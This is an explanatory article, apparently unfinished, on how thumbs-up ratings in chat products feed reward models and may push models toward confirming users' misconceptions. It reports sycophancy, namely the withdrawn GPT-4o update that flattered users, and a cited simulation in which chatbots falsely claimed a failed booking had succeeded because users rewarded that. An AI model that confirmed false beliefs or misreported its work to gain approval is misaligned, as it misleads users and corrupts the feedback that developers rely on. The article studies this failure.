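# User thumbs-up ratings as a training signal for factual claims in chat products

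## What the thumbs buttons record and how ratings reach training

Chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a similar reaction. Developers use these ratings to find faults and to compare versions of the language model behind the product. Some also train the model on them, so that later answers are more like the ones people approved of. Many of those answers state facts, but the raters are whoever is using the product, and nobody asks them to check a claim before rating it. A thumbs-up may mean that the answer was true, or that it agreed with what the user already believed.

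Suppose a woman has believed since school that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. She asks a chatbot, which answers that they can't, because the Wall is only a few metres wide. She presses thumbs-down and closes the window.

The company now has the conversation, the answer and a thumbs-down, but it does not know why she pressed the button. She may have resented the correction, found the answer curt or hit the wrong button. The company also does not know what she believed, because her question was neutral. Had she begun with "I've always read that...", the text would hold a clue. Nothing in the record shows whether the answer was true, and a historian who presses the same button after catching a chatbot in a wrong date leaves a record of the same form.

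The story about the Wall is a misconception, a false factual belief that many people hold. The chatbot gave this user a correcting answer, one that contradicts her false belief. If it had agreed with her, it would have given a confirming answer. Confirming answers can be true when the user is right.

Some products ask for a reason after a thumbs-down, but the reasons are of limited help. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a chatbot that Meta put on a public website with a short menu of complaints, including "Nonsensical / Incorrect". The woman and the historian would both have ticked that item, and so would a user who had received gibberish. Even a separate box for "incorrect" would only record that the user thought the answer was wrong.

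### From raw text to a reward

Developers build a chat model in stages, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the order for ChatGPT.

The model is first pre-trained on text, learning to predict what comes next. Meta puts the usual amount of text at trillions of tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Text on that scale is likely to contain both the myth about the Wall and its refutation, and a model that has only been pre-trained can continue either.

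Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example answers. OpenAI uses ideal responses written by people or existing models. The resulting model behaves like an assistant, but its own answers have not yet been rated.

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A score used this way is called a reward signal, and training usually uses several at once. The considerations OpenAI lists include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like them.

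A thumbs-down can't serve as a score for new answers just as it stands. It belongs to an answer that some model has already given, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing answers that no user has seen. The common way round this is a reward model: a second model that learns from past ratings to predict how people would rate any answer put in front of it. It takes a conversation $x$ and a candidate answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. In the simplest arrangement the developer adds up the different scores with weights, here one for correctness and one for predicted user approval:

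$$R(x,y)=w_{\text{correct}}\,r_{\text{correct}}(x,y)+w_{\text{user}}\,r_{\text{user}}(x,y)$$

As an invented example, suppose the correcting answer about the Wall scores 1 for correctness and 0.4 for predicted approval, while the confirming answer scores 0 and 0.8. The confirming answer wins if the weight on approval is more than 2.5 times the weight on correctness, which a developer could reasonably hope to avoid. But if the correctness scorer gives both answers the same score, because the question is obscure or the scorer reproduces the misconception, any positive weight on approval favours the confirming answer.

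The woman's single click would hardly matter. A reward model picks up patterns over many thousands of clicks, so the danger is many people marking down the same kind of correction.

### Comparing two answers, or marking one

The older and better-known source of reward signals is paid raters, whom developers hire to judge answers under written guidelines. Training on their judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that uses both paid raters and ordinary users, with different mathematics for each.

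The paid raters whose judgements trained Meta's helpfulness reward model compared answers in pairs. From their choices the developers fitted the reward model with what statisticians call a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred, and as the gap widens, the probability for the higher-scoring answer approaches one. Because only the difference between the scores matters, anything that would raise or lower both equally, such as a dull topic or a rater's bad mood, has no effect on the probability.

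An ordinary user sees one answer and either rates it or doesn't, so the reward model has to estimate directly the probability that an answer will get a positive rating. In Han and colleagues' work, the positive rating was a heart emoji that Meta AI users could leave on a message. With only one answer rated at a time, differences between users and questions don't cancel out. When a user gives a thumbs-down to an answer that corrects her, the rating doesn't show whether she would have accepted the same correction in kinder words, or how she would have reacted to an answer that confirmed her belief. The reward model has to learn this from different people's ratings on different questions, which vary for reasons that have little to do with the quality of any one answer. *Conversational AI* (2018) reports that in the Alexa Prize, a competition to build conversational bots for Amazon's voice assistant,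 user ratings averaged 2.14 for conversations about the arts and 3.60 for science and technology. The averages alone don't show whether the bots may have been worse at the arts or people who want to discuss the arts may be harder to please.

Topic effects of this sort do less damage in reinforcement learning than they might seem to, because training compares the model's answers to a given question only with one another. However, users' preference for being agreed with affects training directly, because it favors one answer over another to the same question.

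Han and colleagues object that the paid raters used in RLHF may not want what users want, so a model trained to satisfy the raters serves the wrong people. This is a strong argument for tone, length or the choice of a birthday present, where a good answer depends mostly on the user's own preference. It is much weaker for factual questions, such as whether astronauts can see the Great Wall, because the correct answer is the same for everyone who asks. Paid raters hold misconceptions too, but their guidelines can at least include an instruction to look claims up.

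### Reward, measure and alarm

Ratings reach a finished product by three routes, and OpenAI's account of 2025 mentions all of them.

The most direct way to use ratings in training is as a reward. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days. Used this way, the woman's click trains the model slightly away from the correcting answer, and nobody has to read the conversation.

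OpenAI also uses ratings to evaluate models. Before a launch, it runs an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a model and compares how they behave, including their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. The thumbs ratings can be summarized as an approval rate, the share of all thumbs that are up. The test doesn't change the model itself, but if a version that corrects people gets a lower approval rate and the company therefore ships the other one, users' dislike of correction has shaped the product through selection rather than training. A reward model can be used for both selection and training, since it can also score a candidate version before any user tries it. Han and colleagues used theirs for both.

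When a rating is used as an alarm, it only shows staff where to look. OpenAI watched user feedback in the days after the April launch, and says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that specially trained teams will review feedback together with the conversation around it. In Google's general human review of chats, reviewers judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A rating used as an alarm can therefore still lead to training, but only after a person has looked at the answer. A competent reviewer who opened the conversation about the Wall would see that the chatbot was right. An unfair thumbs-down has a decent chance of doing no harm only when ratings are used this way and someone actually checks the conversation.

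### Agreement, flattery and comfort

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. OpenAI's April 2025 notice *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the withdrawn update as overly flattering or agreeable. A few days later, the company widened the description to include validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive acts and reinforcing negative emotions.

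Factual agreement matters most in the Great Wall example. A chatbot that tells the woman she is right has asserted something false, and anyone can check it against the evidence. Flattery concerns the user or her work ("what a perceptive question"), and emotional validation concerns her feelings. Either can be excessive, but often there is no fact to check it against. A chatbot can also do one of the three without the others. It could praise the question warmly and then correct the belief, or confirm the belief without praise.

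If training on thumbs ratings makes a model gush, that shows a change in tone. It also makes it more plausible that the model will falsely confirm what users believe more often, since both please users, but researchers still have to measure how often that happens.

### Earlier chatbots that learned from their users

The Alexa Prize figures are an example of ratings used for measurement. By 2023, at least two companies had published work that fed users' reactions into a reward model, but neither aimed mainly to improve factual accuracy.

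Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) built reward models from three kinds of behaviour by the app's users: whether they kept talking, whether they asked for a replacement answer, and how many stars out of four they gave. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies, usually four, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score, so user feedback affected what people read without changing the chatbot's weights.

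The star ratings were a poor training target because they did little to distinguish good replies from ordinary ones. Users gave four stars to 84.3% of the messages they rated and one star to 1.6%. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.24%, with a margin of error of 2.47 points, so it may have had no effect. In a separate test, a reward model that predicted whether the user would keep talking lengthened conversations by about 51%. The gap is partly due to the measure, since the second model was built to prolong conversations.

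Meta's BlenderBot 3x came closer to what chat products do now. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on 94,428 thumbs from BlenderBot 3's public website and another on 22,928 labels from crowdworkers, who are paid raters hired online. They tested both on messages about which three crowdworkers had agreed. The model trained on thumbs matched the crowdworkers' judgement 80.7% of the time, and the model trained on crowdworker labels matched it 88.8% of the time. Using crowdworkers' judgement as the standard favours the model trained on their labels. The test also measured general quality, since crowdworkers could mark a message down for being inappropriate, off topic, nonsensical, repetitive or ignoring what came before, and falsehood was not among the reasons.

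The two groups also disagreed about individual messages, with crowdworkers judging 53.2% of the chatbot messages that users had marked as nonsensical to be good. Some users were surely careless or mischievous. But if that category came from the menu item that combined "nonsensical" with "incorrect", some may have been objecting to a false claim that a crowdworker let pass, or to a true claim that they thought was false.

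Xu and colleagues also tried cleaning the data by dropping users whose marks disagreed too often with a model's predictions, but that raised accuracy only to 82.0%. On factual questions, such a filter can also remove users who know better than the majority, because their marks look much like a troublemaker's. The best reward model combined cleaned user marks with crowdworkers' labels and reached 89.2%, so the thumbs added a little. The finished chatbot learned from both kinds of label and from separate safety data. Evaluators rated 94.4% of its responses good, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor.

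### What the companies allow themselves to do

All four large companies now reserve the right to use feedback to improve their models, and a click can share more of the conversation than the user may expect. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as of August 2026, says that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may bring the entire conversation into training even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, in its December 2025 version for private customers, describes a similar policy, under which Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's ID and may train on it.

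Gemini users can turn off the setting that lets Google train on their chats, but if they then send feedback, Google receives their last 24 hours of chats and any files in them. Google may keep the reviewed material for up to three years.

Meta is vaguer. Its page on training data lists people's interactions with its AI features as a source and human ratings as a possible label, but does not mention the Like and Dislike buttons in its chatbot. In *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Naidu (2025) interprets Facebook's revised privacy policy to mean that the interactions Meta collects and uses to develop its AI include feedback to the AI. For chats in which a business uses Meta's AI to answer customers, Meta says explicitly that it may use both messages and feedback for improvement.

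These are permissions, so a company that "may" train on a rated conversation might use the rating as a reward, use the text and ignore the rating, or do neither.

The rules for business customers are stricter and vary by company. OpenAI tells these customers that it does not train on their data by default, and that an organisation using its programming interface has to switch on the sharing of ratings before its staff can send any. Anthropic has the same default but, according to its page for commercial products, makes an exception for conversations that users rate, unless the organisation's owner has disabled the rating buttons. Google's *What happens when you send feedback* says that thumbs ratings from workplace and school accounts in Gemini Notebook don't lead to human review. The rater pool, meaning the people whose ratings enter the training data, therefore probably leans towards private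 users and is less likely to include people who ask about a subject at work and have the expertise to spot a mistake.

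## Who presses the buttons, and on which answers

The private users who probably dominate the rater pool are numerous and varied. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. Most of the team worked at OpenAI and could draw on its records. Among adults who had given their age, those under 26 sent about 46% of the messages. Among active users whose first names suggested a gender, about 80% had typically masculine names in the first months after launch, compared with 48% by June 2025. A reward model trained on clicks from early 2023 would have learned from a different group of users than one trained on clicks from 2025.

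Shifts like this make it hard to interpret a change in the ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and academic partners, looked for Claude conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations that users had submitted with feedback, the share of moderate or severe cases appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have come to trust Claude more, but the study also allows that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. The same uncertainty applies to comparisons of approval rates from different years.

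Sharma and colleagues also point out that chatbots with different personalities attract different users. A chatbot's past behaviour therefore affects who will rate it in future. Someone who finds it pedantic may switch to a competitor and stop giving it thumbs-down ratings. Online product reviews have a similar weakness. Most people who buy a novel expected to like it, and readers with strong feelings are more likely to review it than those who thought it was all right.

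The people who ask a particular question are an even narrower group. Someone who is certain that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall has little reason to ask about it. People who have begun to doubt it, children doing homework, and friends arguing about it are more likely to ask. Even a good survey of how many people hold this misconception wouldn't show how many of the people asking hold it.

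Many users also can't easily judge the answers they get. Chatterji and colleagues classed about half of ChatGPT messages as requests for information or advice, and about a tenth as requests for teaching or tutoring. Someone who asks how black holes work usually can't tell a correct explanation from a fluent but wrong one.

### The people who click

Most chatbot users never explain why they rated an answer, so researchers have had to ask them. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation* and found that 76% had used the thumbs buttons. Daily users were more likely than occasional users to have used them, though the link was weak (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). People who had used other AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. Among those who wrote comments, the most common main motive was to help AI development.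 Of the respondents who had never given any kind of feedback, 35% said they hadn't known they could, which was the most common reason.

The respondents were mostly young men, and about a fifth had worked in AI, machine learning or data science. These results can't be generalized to everyone who rates answers, because Cooper and Zafiroglu were looking for people who had given feedback and recruited partly on forums for keen ChatGPT users. They acknowledge that the sample represents neither ChatGPT's users nor those who rate its answers.

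In their results, 53% of the people who used the thumbs said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. These users may have exaggerated, and a single click in a long session would count as using them. But if even some of them were right, a small group of enthusiasts could be supplying a large share of the ratings.

More than three quarters of the respondents also felt confident that they could judge the performance or impact of systems like ChatGPT. The survey didn't test this ability, and it couldn't measure their knowledge of the subjects they asked about.

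The companies could describe their raters much better than this, but none of the large ones appears to have done so. Cooper and Zafiroglu noted that the number and characteristics of ChatGPT users who give feedback were not public. A year later, Chatterji and colleagues broke down ChatGPT's users by age, country, education and occupation, but did not do the same for the users who rate answers. The companies also don't publish how often users rate factual answers, or what share of the ratings comes from the most active raters.

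### About one answer in a thousand

Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of messages from Meta AI's chatbot received a Love reaction. To leave one, a user had to hold a finger on the message and pick the heart.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how often ChatGPT users rate answers, but the paper by Chatterji and colleagues has enough data for a rough estimate. They sampled one in every 10,000 conversations from June 2024 to June 2025 and found about 60,000 rated answers to which the user had then replied. Users sent 451 million messages a day at the start of that year and 2,627 million at the end. The midpoint is about 1.5 billion a day, or 560 billion over the year, so a one-in-10,000 sample would contain about 56 million messages. The 60,000 rated answers are about 0.1% of that. The true rate is probably higher, because the sample leaves out everyone who rated an answer and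 then left, as the woman who asked about the Great Wall did.

At a rate of one in a thousand, a factual question that the chatbot answers 10,000 times brings in about ten reactions. Even if every answer were equally good, the count would vary by chance, falling between five and sixteen about 94% of the time. If the company showed half of the askers a blunt correction about the Wall and the other half a gentle one to learn which people prefer, it would get about five reactions to each and couldn't tell a real preference from chance. With so few clicks, it also matters a great deal whether people who feel vindicated are more likely to click than people who have just learned something.

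Ten is probably too many for a factual question, because people don't spread their reactions evenly. Han and colleagues found that Love reactions clustered in conversations where people were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. Users often left Love reactions to say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. When the team read a sample, they found factual answers among the loved messages too, but described them as "perceived as correct".

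Ratings this sparse can still be useful in bulk. Meta's A/B test gave each version of its model about a million prompts. At this rate, each version would get about 1,000 reactions, enough to detect a sizeable overall difference between two models. For training, Meta assembled 100,000 loved messages. Collecting that many at the normal rate would take about 100 million messages. But many of the loved messages came from conversations in which nobody had asked for a fact, so a reward model can learn little about factual answers from them.

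Meta's training data also counted silence as a negative, because Han and colleagues labelled a message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. A user who asks for the boiling point of ethanol, reads the right number and goes back to work without leaving a heart therefore produces the same label as one who gives up in frustration. This matters a good deal if the developer treats the reward model's prediction as a measure of how good a factual answer is, though it hardly matters if the model is only meant to predict hearts.

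### What people write back

Users also react in words. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024) proposed collecting remarks such as "thank you!" and "that's wrong", as well as cases where a user rephrases a question. Researchers can study these reactions without a company's help by using public collections of chat logs. One of them, WildChat, contains conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models.

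Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It found them in 12.8% of conversations and 5.7% of messages. The share of messages is dozens of times the rate at which people seem to press the thumbs buttons. These figures depend heavily on what a researcher counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the second messages. They counted rephrased requests and requests for more detail as feedback, though many people would regard these as just carrying on the conversation.

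Complaints outnumber praise in these logs. Shi and colleagues counted 13,582 conversations with some dissatisfaction and 5,447 with some satisfaction, and Liu and colleagues also found that praise was rare. By contrast, 86% of the ratings in the sample of 60,000 rated ChatGPT answers were thumbs-up. The share of top ratings on Chai's app was similar, with 84% giving four stars out of four.

Chatterji and colleagues also had a model read users' next messages in ChatGPT, and it classed several times as many as satisfied as it did dissatisfied. At least part of the contrast with WildChat must therefore come from the users or the definitions, rather than from people clicking when they're pleased and typing when they're annoyed. Shi and colleagues counted "revise it" as dissatisfaction, though a person may say that about a draft they quite like.

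In the same exercise, Chatterji and colleagues compared thumbs with how satisfied the user sounded in their next message. After a thumbs-up, that message was 9.5 times more likely to sound satisfied than dissatisfied. After a thumbs-down, the two were about equally likely. Thumbs therefore carry some information about how the user felt, but a thumbs-down often didn't mean that the conversation had gone badly.

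The comparison is rough because satisfaction is hard to detect in text. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the model's agreement with human annotators was 0.14, and the annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.20.

By both measures, people were happier with ChatGPT's answers to requests for information or advice than with work it did for them. In the model's classification, technical help and creating images or other media had the lowest ratios of satisfied to dissatisfied messages. This may be because users can easily see when a program crashes or a portrait has six fingers, whereas a wrong date looks the same as a right one.

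What praise means also depends on who uses the site. Liu and colleagues compared WildChat with logs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people test models against each other. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were better written than average, perhaps because users were thanking the model for handling a demanding task. In the Arena logs, they were the worst of the prompts examined, and many came from people who were trying to talk the model into something harmful and praised it to keep it going. In both sets of logs, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than usual. A developer who trained on all this praise would reward both good work and misbehaviour.

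### Users and paid raters compared

A developer that hires raters can choose them, much as Cooper and Zafiroglu did when they recruited some of their survey respondents through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for research. They accepted only people with at least ten earlier submissions and an approval rate of 95% or more, put attention checks in the survey, and paid the equivalent of £9 an hour. Such checks remove many careless participants, but they don't show whether someone knows a subject such as medieval history.

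If the guidelines tell a paid rater to look claims up, the developer pays for the time this takes. A chatbot user is given two small icons and usually clicks one just after reading the answer. When Cooper and Zafiroglu examined ChatGPT, people couldn't change their feedback once they had sent it. If the woman had looked up the Great Wall the next morning and found that the chatbot was right, she couldn't have changed her thumbs-down.

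Users are also less accountable for their ratings than paid raters are. A developer can give the same answer to several paid raters, see whether they agree, and stop using those who do bad work. Chatbots usually write a new answer each time, so often only one user sees it, and nobody asks her to justify her rating.

These controls make paid raters more careful but don't give them expert knowledge. Chatterji and colleagues didn't show their own annotators the chatbot's answers, partly because judging them can require a specialist. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), human checkers set aside 16 of 110 answers to difficult questions because they didn't know the subject. A rater who is paid by the item and has no "don't know" box may guess instead.

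Users rate answers for free, and they know what they wanted. A paid rater may admire a pasta recipe that is useless to the vegan who asked for it. Some users also have knowledge that a developer would struggle to hire. A historian may have the original letter on her desk, and a mechanic may try the suggested repair and find that the part doesn't fit. Their complaints can reveal errors where no tester would have looked. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI used answers ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual, together with extra labelled comparisons, to reduce GPT-4's tendency to make things up.

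Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much a user's written complaint helps a model fix an answer. They had a model insert errors into good answers, for instance by swapping a name or reversing cause and effect, and then asked that model and a smaller one to improve the altered answers. The larger model fixed 86.3% of the errors unaided and 95.6% with a message describing the error. The smaller model's rate rose from 42.7% to 77.9%. With real complaints from chat logs, the larger model's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%.

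These gains are large, but a model had filtered the real complaints. It judged that only 47.9% of them would apply to everyone who asked the same question and that the rest were personal, like the vegan's. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these judgments.

The planted errors were real errors, so following the message made the answer more accurate. In the chat logs, nobody knew for certain whether the user was right, and a repair counted as successful if the new answer addressed the complaint. If a user had written "no, astronauts can see it" and the model had changed its answer to agree, that could have counted as a success.

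## What a rating can and cannot say about whether a claim is true

Users can report a false answer only if they can tell it is false, which depends on the kind of claim. Someone who asks for a short program can run it within seconds. Someone who asks when the last train leaves will find out at the station that evening. But someone who asks whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon won't learn whether the answer was right by using it. They would have to make the effort to look it up and then decide which source to trust.

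Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the programs a chatbot writes work, and that users who rate them give a thumbs-up to 90% of the working ones and 30% of the broken ones. Out of 200 rated programs, 90 working and 30 broken ones get a thumbs-up, so three quarters of the liked programs work. Now suppose half of the chatbot's answers about some point of medieval history are true, and the users know nothing about it. They will like true and false answers at the same rate, so half of the liked answers will be true, the same share as before. The ratings may help identify clear or polite answers, but they give no information about which answers are true.

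If users already have beliefs about a historical period, their ratings of claims about it are only as accurate as those beliefs. A medievalist's thumbs-down is good evidence that a claim about the Middle Ages is wrong, but it reflects what she knew before she asked.

Immediate tests can also miss mistakes. A script that averages a column of figures may run without an error but leave out the last row, and a user who sees a plausible number may well be satisfied.

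For claims like the train time, it matters whether the user rates the answer before or after finding out if it was true. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 200 people to shop in an imaginary store with a chatbot's help. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. They decided whether to buy, rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Half used a chatbot trained on simulated customers' immediate reactions, and its score fell from 3.74 to 2.65 once buyers knew what they had bought. The other half used a chatbot trained on reactions that took simulated outcomes into account, and its score barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71.

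In Liang and colleagues' study, users gave the two chatbots almost the same immediate ratings, but the regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for one and 23% for the other. A company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Among users of the better chatbot, immediate ratings did correlate with how well the purchase had turned out, but there was no significant correlation among users of the other.

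Thumbs ratings in a chat product are usually closer to the shopper's first rating than to the second, because the person who misses the last train would have to reopen the conversation, find the answer and rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated a similar case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, in which a chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed. The simulated users tended to react badly if the chatbot admitted the error and well if it claimed to have made the booking, because they couldn't see that it had failed.

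### Why a fair-minded user may distrust a correction

Even a user who is neither stubborn nor vain, and who weighs the evidence impartially, can mark down a true correction. A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows how. A question has two possible answers, yes and no. Let $p$ be the user's confidence in her belief, and $q$ the share of such questions that she thinks the chatbot gets right. In the model, she considers the chatbot equally accurate whether her belief is true or false, and she doesn't expect her belief to influence its answer.

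Suppose the woman is 80% confident that astronauts can see the Wall and thinks the chatbot is right 90% of the time. If the chatbot agrees with her, either both are right, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. She should therefore give the confirming answer a 0.72/0.74 chance of being right, or 0.97. If the chatbot disagrees, either she is wrong and it is right (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18), or she is right and it is wrong (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08). The contradicting answer gets 0.18/0.26, or 0.69. In general:

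$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{confirms})=\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}$$

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{contradicts})=\frac{(1-p)q}{(1-p)q+p(1-q)}$$

She will think a contradicting answer more likely right than wrong only if $q$ is greater than $p$, meaning that she trusts the chatbot more than she trusts her own belief. With $q$ fixed at 0.9, the two answers fare as follows:

| Her confidence in her belief | How likely a confirming answer seems | How likely a contradicting answer seems |
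|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.08 |

These figures are degrees of belief, so predicting clicks from them requires a further assumption. If the woman pressed thumbs-up for every answer that seemed more likely right than wrong, then at 80% confidence she would give both answers a thumbs-up. The confirming answer is more likely to get a thumbs-up only if she is more likely to press it the surer she is of an answer, or if her confidence is above 90%. Both conditions are plausible, but neither follows from the model.

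A user who favours answers that confirm her beliefs is being reasonable. Suppose she holds 100 beliefs with 80% confidence and 80 are true. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time will confirm 74 beliefs, 72 of them correctly, and contradict 26, 18 of them correctly. Confirming answers are more reliable for her, so her ratings favour accuracy on the whole. But they also count against the 18 correct contradictions, which are the answers she most needed.

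The idea comes from Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005), which uses an economic model of news outlets whose audiences judge their quality partly by whether a report fits what the audience already believes. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, a plain-language account of the study, explains that an outlet concerned about its reputation for accuracy will hesitate to publish evidence its audience finds improbable, even if the outlet believes it. In the model, this slant can leave everyone worse off, including the audience.

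Gentzkow and Shapiro's model also predicts less slant when the audience gets independent evidence of what happened. A chatbot that always told people the train time they hoped for would soon lose its reputation, but users can't go to the Moon to check whether the Great Wall is visible from there. In the model, competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce slant. A user who asks a second chatbot the same question might benefit in the same way, unless its developer trained it on the same kind of approval.

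### How agreement can earn trust it doesn't deserve

The woman's reasoning assumes that her belief doesn't influence the answer. Suppose the chatbot began to agree with her every time. It would confirm all 100 of her beliefs, though only 80 are true, and if she didn't notice the change, she would still give each confirmation a 97% chance of being right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar problem. If a chatbot picks examples that fit a user's hypothesis and she takes them for a fair sample, each one makes her more confident, even if she has no bias of her own, though she has learned nothing about the world.

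A user may judge a chatbot's accuracy partly by how it does on other tasks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people carry beliefs about an AI system from one kind of task to the next, so a user may trust a chatbot more on history because it fixed her spreadsheets. Her estimate of its accuracy may also depend on whether it agrees with her.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied how people judge advisers when nobody tells them who was right. In their experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two briefly flashed boxes held more dots, then heard the opinion of one of four recorded advisers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half the volunteers heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.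 Even without the tone, the more accurate advisers changed people's minds more. When asked to rate the advisers, volunteers also rated the more accurate ones higher, but in the group without the tone this difference could have been due to chance.

Agreement can explain how they managed this. If a person is right with probability $u$ and an independent adviser with probability $v$, they agree with probability

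$$uv+(1-u)(1-v)$$

The researchers adjusted the task so that volunteers were right about 71% of the time. At that level, the better advisers would agree with them on about 62% of trials and the worse ones on about 54%, so people who trust whoever agrees with them more often will trust the better advisers. But on a topic where people are right only 30% of the time, the better advisers agree with them on 38% of questions and the worse ones on 46%, so the same habit leads people to trust the worse advisers.

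Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people also give more weight to agreement when they feel sure. This usually helps, because people tend to be more accurate when they are confident. It does harm when someone is confidently wrong, as with a misconception held since school. A chatbot that agrees with the misconception then gains more trust than one that agrees with a hesitant guess.

Real users don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and they may accept more or fewer corrections than the model predicts. In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people with extreme beliefs hardly moved when an AI system confirmed them but moved more when it contradicted them. The usual variants of Bayes' rule tend to predict smaller movements at the extremes, so the bottom rows of the table may understate how often users accept corrections. But people in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026)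 didn't always follow an AI system's verdict on news stories, though perfectly calibrated users would have, given its accuracy. If chatbot users also give AI too little credit, they will reject more corrections than the model predicts. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also found people switching away from a view that the AI had just supported, which no value of $q$ above one half can explain.

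### Wanting a belief to be true

The rival explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence in favour of what they would like to be true. On this account, a user marks down a correction because she dislikes it, and her dislike also makes it seem improbable to her.

The effects of political motives are hard to separate from those of prior beliefs. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises two common experiments for changing other things that affect reasoning along with the motive. In one, researchers describe identical methods as having reached either a politically welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute identical information either to a source that people favour politically or to one they don't. An unwelcome conclusion is often also one that people had good reason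 to think unlikely, so someone with no political motive might doubt it just as much.

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) avoids this problem. Thaler asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, and had each person name a figure that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the answer was higher or lower than their figure. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they had to judge which. Because they considered both directions equally likely ($p$ = 1/2 in the notation used here), an impartial reasoner could learn nothing about the source from the message.

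People still judged messages that suited their party to be 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages that went against it. Their trust in messages on neutral topics fell in between. They also trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that corrected them, but only on topics where Thaler expected them to have a motive. A second study with a new sample a year later confirmed the main results.

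Motivated reasoning therefore exists, but its measured effect is small compared with the effect of ordinary belief in the model. If people's judgements centred on 50%, a 9-point gap would be the difference between 54.5% and 45.5%. An impartial user who was 54.5% confident in her belief would show the same gap towards a source as likely to be wrong as right. If she were 80% confident, the gap would be 60 points. This compares an experimental result with an illustration, and stronger motives may have larger effects, as Thaler found among stronger partisans.

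Few people have a stake in whether astronauts can see the Great Wall, so prior belief probably explains most thumbs-down ratings on questions like that better than motive does. Motive may matter more for questions about crime or climate change. It may also matter if a user has just argued about the Wall with her brother, since Thaler found that people also favoured flattering news about their own performance.

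A developer who wants users to accept corrections more readily can show good evidence. This should persuade an impartial user, but it may do less for someone who wants the correction to be false.

### When wrong ratings cancel out

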